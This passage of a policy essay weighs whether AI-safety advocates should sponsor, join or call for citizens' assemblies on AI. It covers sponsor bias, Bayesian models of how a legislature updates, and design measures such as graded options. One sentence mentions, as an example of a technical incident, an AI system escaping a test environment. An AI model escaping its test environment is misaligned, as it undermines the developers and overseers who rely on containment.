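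Researchers have not measured this effect directly for AI assemblies. Sloman and colleagues say that an organiser's interest in the outcome would make a deliberation's impartiality questionable, but they did not vary the organiser in the first experiment. Germann's *Mini-publics, lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs*, a survey experiment with 1,308 people, found that involving a mini-public can make a decision seem substantially more legitimate, but that even minor biases in its composition matter. This finding concerns who took part, not who paid, though people who mind a slight bias in how members are selected would probably also mind a partisan sponsor.

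A neutral sponsor may also be hard to find, and the choice may be between sponsors that different people distrust. Drinks companies called the container deposit jury biased even though a government had commissioned it and a university was running it.

### Audiences that ignore the sponsor and opponents who quote anything

The politician in the example is unusually careful. Most people hear about an assembly from a headline or a 20-second report, and would not remember who paid for it. If the safety group tilted the process without the politician knowing, she would treat the results as neutral evidence. Her average belief would then rise from 50% to about 57%, which would help the sponsor until she found out.

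In a contested debate, the sponsor's funding probably wouldn't go unnoticed for long, since opponents would gain from publicising it whichever way the members voted. Ministers' advisers and lobbyists would look up the sponsor anyway, so the people closest to a decision would be the most likely to discount the result.

Another objection is that opponents will cite any result selectively, so its content hardly matters. If members backed a pause by 55% to 45%, an opponent could say that nearly half of them had voted against it even after days of alarming testimony. If there were no assembly to cite, the same opponent would cite a poll that supported their view.

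If opponents could quote an assembly against frontier rules equally well whether or not the informed public wanted those rules, a careful listener would learn nothing from the quotation. In practice, some results are much easier to misuse than others. Opponents can quote a clear majority against a pause in full, but a speaker who presents 45% as a rejection risks having someone cite the other figure.

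## What advocates could do about the risk

Even if all five premises are true, safety advocates might still be right to champion or sponsor citizens' assemblies on AI. The premises describe ways in which an assembly could damage frontier-risk policy, but the decision also depends on how much good a favourable result would do and whether the assembly would happen without advocates' support. Advocates also have four choices, and the premises apply differently to each.

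| Choice | Premises that apply | What advocates can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 1 to 4, whenever somebody else holds an assembly | Nothing inside the assembly |
| Give evidence to an assembly run by others | 1 to 4, but a good witness makes 1 less likely | Part of what members hear |
| Call for a public body to hold one | 1 to 4 | Whether it happens, but seldom the remit |
| Sponsor one | 3 to 5, plus 1 and 2 if the remit is broad | The remit and the choice of organisers |

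### Assemblies that will happen anyway

Staying away from an assembly spares advocates any blame for its result, but it protects frontier-risk policy only if it prevents the assembly, and other people are already organising them. A university held the Swiss assembly. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. After looking at subjects such as bias, accuracy and the environmental footprint of data centres, they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

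Ireland could hold a more influential citizens' assembly on AI. In December 2025, RTÉ reported that a parliamentary committee wanted one on AI, digitalisation and technology. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, said AI would transform every sector of the economy, including education, healthcare and public services. Members of an assembly with such a broad remit could easily leave out frontier risk, as the Swiss members did.

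In September 2026 the campaign Citizens' Track on AI scheduled workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington, DC, to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The campaign names about 30 supporting organisations, including Missions Publiques and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. If many communities use the toolkit, its background reading and suggested questions will affect what they all discuss. If advocates ignore it, dozens of groups might deliberate on AI without reading anything about loss of control.

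Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a related argument among advocates about whether to build a popular movement. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement that takes up everybody's concerns will end up dropping existential risk. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, replies that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that if the safety community keeps out of politics, "its concerns will be left out". Leicht's worry is about movements that advocates could choose not to build, so McCoy has the better argument when a parliament or university has already decided to hold an assembly.

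Advocates might give assemblies low priority even if they didn't think assemblies could weaken the case for AI safety. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers on AI and democracy should pay more attention to enduring publics than to mini-publics, which meet for a limited time. An advocate who agrees might put their effort into trade unions or political parties instead.

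### Giving evidence

Advocates can easily offer a witness on frontier risk to an assembly that might otherwise have none. In Brussels, organisers planned to hold an assembly of about 65 residents on responsible digital technology in autumn 2026. Hannaert (2026) reports in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* that two staff members of FARI, an AI institute run by two Brussels universities, joined its expert group. The group advises the residents, helps analyse their proposals and monitors the quality of the process. A safety researcher in a similar group could raise frontier risk, but would also have to help members with the subjects they cared about more.

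Camille B., the Paris organiser who warned about dilution, advised people with the right credentials to contact the organisers in their own country and offer to contribute. Because members can often request speakers, Camille B. also wanted scientists to appear on television or popular YouTube channels so that ordinary members would think of them. Some governments, such as France's, might not want to invite speakers worried about safety, but Camille B. doubted that they would refuse one the members had requested. Donors could pay for videos and documentaries in several languages, and should be open about their reasons.

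Camille B. also warned advocates not to take over the agenda or present one account of how AI could cause a catastrophe as definitive. A careless witness could strengthen the argument for racing, because some people who hear that AI may become extremely powerful conclude that their country should build it first.

Camille B. also made a riskier suggestion: that well-read people consider becoming members of assemblies that accept volunteers, as long as they disclose any conflict of interest and don't flood the assembly with applications. If opponents learned that a post on a safety-minded forum had encouraged its readers to apply, they could call the whole assembly packed. Unlike witnesses, who can openly argue for a view, members are there to represent people who may never have heard of it.

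Even an excellent witness can do little when an assembly's remit is narrow. The Snohomish residents were deciding how a county should use AI, so testimony about human extinction would have been irrelevant.

### Calling for an assembly or paying for one

Calling for a public assembly makes sense if advocates want its result to carry weight. Landemore argues that only public authorities can provide official standing, public funding and a commitment to act on the results. The demand is also likely to be popular. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, published by DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that promotes assemblies, cites a 2020 survey in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, 77% of respondents thought it important for their government to create citizens' assemblies.

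The government would normally write the remit, and Extinction Rebellion found that it can be far from what campaigners asked for. Advocates could publish the exact question they want an assembly to answer, and say beforehand which questions would not meet their demand. A complaint about the remit is more convincing if advocates make it before they know the result.

An advocacy group that sponsors an assembly can put frontier risk in the remit, which largely prevents dilution. Money is not necessarily an obstacle, since a citizens' jury costs far less than a full assembly. The main drawback is that people who hear the findings may suspect the group of tilting the process. To reduce that suspicion, the group could share sponsorship with an organisation that disagrees with it, much as Greenpeace did with a nanoscience centre. The two would then have to agree on the question, and the partner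 might want a milder one.

### When a result can start or stop a law

Whether advocates should want a new assembly depends on what decision-makers would do without it. Suppose a legislature will pass rules for frontier AI if it is at least 50% confident that a well-informed public wants them. Like the politician in the sponsorship example, the legislature doubles its odds that the public wants the rules if a neutral assembly backs them, and cuts those odds to a third if the assembly refuses. These figures are invented, but other figures would produce the same pattern.

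If the legislature starts out 60% confident, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The assembly's backing raises the odds to 3, or 75% confidence, and its refusal lowers them to 0.5, or 33%. If the legislature starts out 40% confident, the odds are about 0.67, so backing raises its confidence to 57% and refusal lowers it to 18%.

| Confidence at the start | Decision without an assembly | If the assembly backs the rules | If it refuses |
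|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No law | 46%, no law | 13%, no law |
| 40% | No law | 57%, law | 18%, no law |
| 60% | Law | 75%, law | 33%, no law |
| 80% | Law | 89%, law | 57%, law |

If support for a law in the legislature starts at 60%, the law would pass without an assembly, so the assembly can only stop it, whereas at 40% the assembly can only help it pass. If support starts below a third or above three-quarters, the legislature will do the same thing whatever the assembly decides, although a second assembly might then make a difference.

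Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) illustrates a version of this problem with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and will convict if that rises to 50%. Without evidence she always acquits, so the prosecutor has nothing to lose from an investigation. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that the prosecutor would have had nothing to gain if the judge had started at or above 50%.

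The example also shows why a prosecutor might be tempted to skew an investigation. One that revealed the whole truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. But the prosecutor can design one that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven if the defendant is innocent. When it points to guilt, the judge is exactly 50% sure that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts even though she knows how the investigation was designed. This happens 60% of the time, so the conviction rate doubles.

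An advocate would be wrong to conclude that an assembly should be slightly too easy to win, for practical reasons as well as because it would be dishonest. The judge knows exactly how far the investigation leans towards guilt, but no legislature could measure an assembly's tilt. If a legislature suspected even slightly more tilt than there was, the assembly's backing would no longer raise its confidence to 50%. With the tilt that the politician suspected in the sponsorship example, an assembly could start a law only if confidence was already between 39% and 50%, instead of between 33% and 50%. It could stop a law when confidence was as high as 89%, instead of 75%.

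### Why advocates cannot count on a gain

A legislature can't expect an assembly to raise its confidence on average. If it did, it would already have a reason to be more confident. In the example that starts at 40%, it should expect a 56% chance that the assembly backs the rules, which would raise the legislature's confidence to 57%, and a 44% chance that the assembly refuses, which would lower it to 18%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average out at the original 40%.

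Someone whose beliefs differ from the legislature's can expect an assembly to shift the legislature's view. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove in *Information Validates the Prior* that, under fairly ordinary conditions, each side expects new evidence to bring the other closer to its own view. An advocate who is 80% sure that an informed public wants frontier rules would see a 72% chance of the assembly backing those rules. She would expect the legislature's confidence that an informed public wants them to rise from 40% to about 46% on average. An opponent who is only 20% sure would expect it to fall to about 37%. Both could sincerely call for the same assembly, but at least one would be wrong about what to expect.

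An advocate's optimism is useful only if she forecasts the assembly's result better than the legislature does, and she may not. Transformer describes the AI safety field as "mostly talking to itself", and people who talk mostly to each other can easily misjudge what strangers will think after a week of conflicting testimony. An inexpensive test would be to hold a few practice sessions with randomly chosen residents and write down a forecast before each one.

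Advocates can also gain from an assembly because they value the possible outcomes unequally. If the legislature starts at 40% confidence, a rise to 57% produces a law, while a fall to 18% has no immediate effect. If it starts at 60%, a law is already certain, so an assembly can only put it at risk. The advocate who is 80% sure would expect the legislature's confidence to rise slightly, to about 63% on average, but the chance of a law to fall to 72%.

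Real legislatures are less mechanical. If each extra point of confidence in public support made a law stricter by the same amount, the possible gains and losses from an assembly would balance on average. Legislators may also be quite sure that the public wants frontier rules and still hold back because of lobbying or fear of China. In that case they would learn little from an assembly's support, but its refusal to support the rules would give them an excuse not to act.

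The starting point also differs between policies. A government could be close to requiring safety tests but far from agreeing to a pause. Advocates there have little to lose by asking an assembly about a pause, but they would risk losing the testing law if they asked about that too. They should be more cautious about assemblies as their policies become more likely to pass without one. This is awkward because a movement is most likely to get an assembly when its influence is growing.

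### Which tasks to give an assembly

Some of the risk comes from asking citizens the wrong questions. In August 2026, Xiyue divided AI governance into four tasks. In the first two, assemblies would judge values and acceptable risk, and specialists would diagnose technical incidents such as an AI system's escape from a test environment.

The third task, responding to emergencies, is harder to assign because officials have to act quickly but also need public authority. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set limits on emergency powers in advance. For example, members might decide that a regulator may order a company to shut down a model for 30 days but must then justify the order in public. The last task is to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue thinks assemblies suit this too, because members would compare what officials did with norms the public had already accepted.

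A vote on a pause combines a judgement about acceptable risk with technical and diplomatic forecasts about whether a pause would work, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the tasks above. Advocates could separate the judgement from the forecasts by asking a conditional question, such as "If independent experts put the chance that a system would cause a catastrophe above 1%, what should the government require before anyone builds it?" Members could answer that without deciding which experts were right about today's systems. They would also find it hard to dismiss extinction risk in their answers.

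A conditional answer would stay useful if the experts changed their estimate, so it is less likely to become misleading. But it puts less pressure on a minister, who can accept the principle and say that nobody has met the condition. Someone would also still have to choose the experts.

### Design measures and their costs

Advocates can also push for rules that make an unfavourable result less likely to mislead people, whoever runs the assembly. None of the measures below requires members to reach a particular conclusion.

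| Measure | Risk it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate question on frontier risk | Dilution | Members may answer with a rejection or dismissal |
| Graded options instead of yes or no | A "no" to a pause that hides support for strict rules | A pause is less likely to win outright |
| Witnesses from opposing sides | Silence about frontier risk, and charges of bias | More time, and a rare view may look as common as its rival |
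| Independent control of the agenda | Suspicion of the sponsor | Advocates may pay for sessions that don't help them |
| Published vote shares and minority views | Selective quotation | A narrow majority looks weaker |
| A date for reconvening | An outdated verdict | More money, and an excuse to wait |

Asking members a separate question about frontier risk involves the most difficult trade-off. Members with a broad remit may say nothing about this risk, but opponents have trouble using that silence against AI safety. Members who must answer a question about it may vote against the policy that advocates want. Advocates who think their evidence will persuade members should want the question, while those who doubt it may prefer a broad remit, even if frontier risk gets less attention. The question should also be asked alongside others on jobs or privacy, so that members can still set their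 own priorities.

Graded options have the largest effect on how a result looks. Suppose 100 members choose among four policies, each stricter than the last.

| Policy | Members who choose it | Members who want at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 10 | 100 |
| Compulsory safety standards | 38 | 90 |
| Standards and a slowdown | 22 | 52 |
| Standards and a pause | 30 | 30 |

If those members could only vote yes or no on a pause, and voted the same way, they would reject it by 70 to 30. With graded options, the report can say that 90 want binding rules and 52 want at least a slowdown. Both descriptions are true, but the second is much more informative for a minister. Graded options are worse for advocates who would accept only a pause, because adding a middle option could deprive a pause of its majority, as it did in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

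Whoever writes the list of options can also steer the result. For example, a list of five mild options and one severe one would make the severe one look eccentric. To limit this, members could draft the list themselves, or witnesses from each side could agree on it before the assembly meets.

Balanced witnesses and an independent agenda work best together. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) compare an outside organiser to a supplier of election systems, who has the expertise to run the process but no part in the decision. AI companies have the same problem as safety groups. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* objects that when AI laboratories consult the public, they set the agenda themselves and often exclude key questions. A safety group that wants to make this criticism of Meta or OpenAI has to let others control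 its own assembly. It could publicly fix one question at the start and let an independent board choose everything else, including witnesses who disagree with the group.

Organisers should publish vote totals, because a few members can decide the result in a small assembly. In an assembly of 40 people, a 55% majority is 22 votes to 18, and two members changing their minds would produce a tie. A written minority view would also record members' reasons, which would help readers distinguish those who thought a pause was unworkable from those who thought the danger wasn't real. Organisers should leave out names so that nobody feels pressure from the rest of the group.

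Setting a date to reconvene deals with Camille B.'s fear that a verdict will still stand after its evidence is out of date. AI can change a great deal in a year, so an event may be a better trigger than a date. Ovadya and colleagues describe decisions that bind an authority for two years or until a specific event, such as a model passing a benchmark. They also describe processes that start automatically when a condition is met. For example, an assembly on frontier risk could reconvene when a system first completes a dangerous task in testing. Officials could not then choose whether to call it, but they would need to keep organisers and money ready for a meeting that might never happen.

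Ovadya and colleagues also warn against giving an assembly binding power if its members are poorly informed or unrepresentative, because the authority would be committing itself to a badly made decision. For that reason, the campaigners who marched for binding assemblies in London would do better to ask for an advisory assembly first, see how well it works, and seek binding powers for a later one.

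### If an informed assembly still refuses

Suppose an assembly has independent organisers, excellent witnesses on both sides and a clear question about frontier risk, and its members still reject strict rules. A democrat could fairly say that advocates should ask what they can learn from this result, instead of worrying so much about how others might use it. If people who have studied the danger for several days don't want strict rules, those rules may be the wrong remedy, and stopping the assembly from meeting would only have hidden that.

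Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how the public might judge different proposals. An assembly can explain its reasons. If 40 or 100 attentive members found the case for a pause unconvincing, witnesses may have presented it poorly, or the case itself may be weak. Either possibility should trouble a group that expects to persuade legislators around the world.

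This reply is strongest on questions of value. Members may understand the danger and decide that a small risk of catastrophe is worth taking for better medicine. Advocates can disagree, but they have no special authority to overrule the members. Even on these questions, though, one country's citizens can't accept a risk of human extinction on behalf of people elsewhere.

An assembly's verdict has less force on questions of fact. Whether developers can keep control of a system doesn't depend on how many members believe they can, and a conscientious group may get this wrong because one witness was unusually persuasive. Using the numbers in the legislature example, an advocate who was 80% sure that the informed public wanted frontier rules should lower her confidence to 57% after a neutral assembly rejects them, and to 31% after a second, independent assembly does the same. The second assembly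 would need different witnesses as well as different members, since the same witnesses might lead it to the same mistake.

Advocates could abuse this distinction by dismissing every result they dislike as an error of fact and accepting every result they like as the public's considered view. To prevent this, they could say publicly, before an assembly meets, which results would change their minds and by how much. For example, a group might commit to dropping its demand for a pause and campaigning for licences instead if two well-run assemblies agreed that the danger was real but rejected a pause. Its opponents could make a matching commitment, and the two sides could then agree on the question to put to the assemblies and split the cost.
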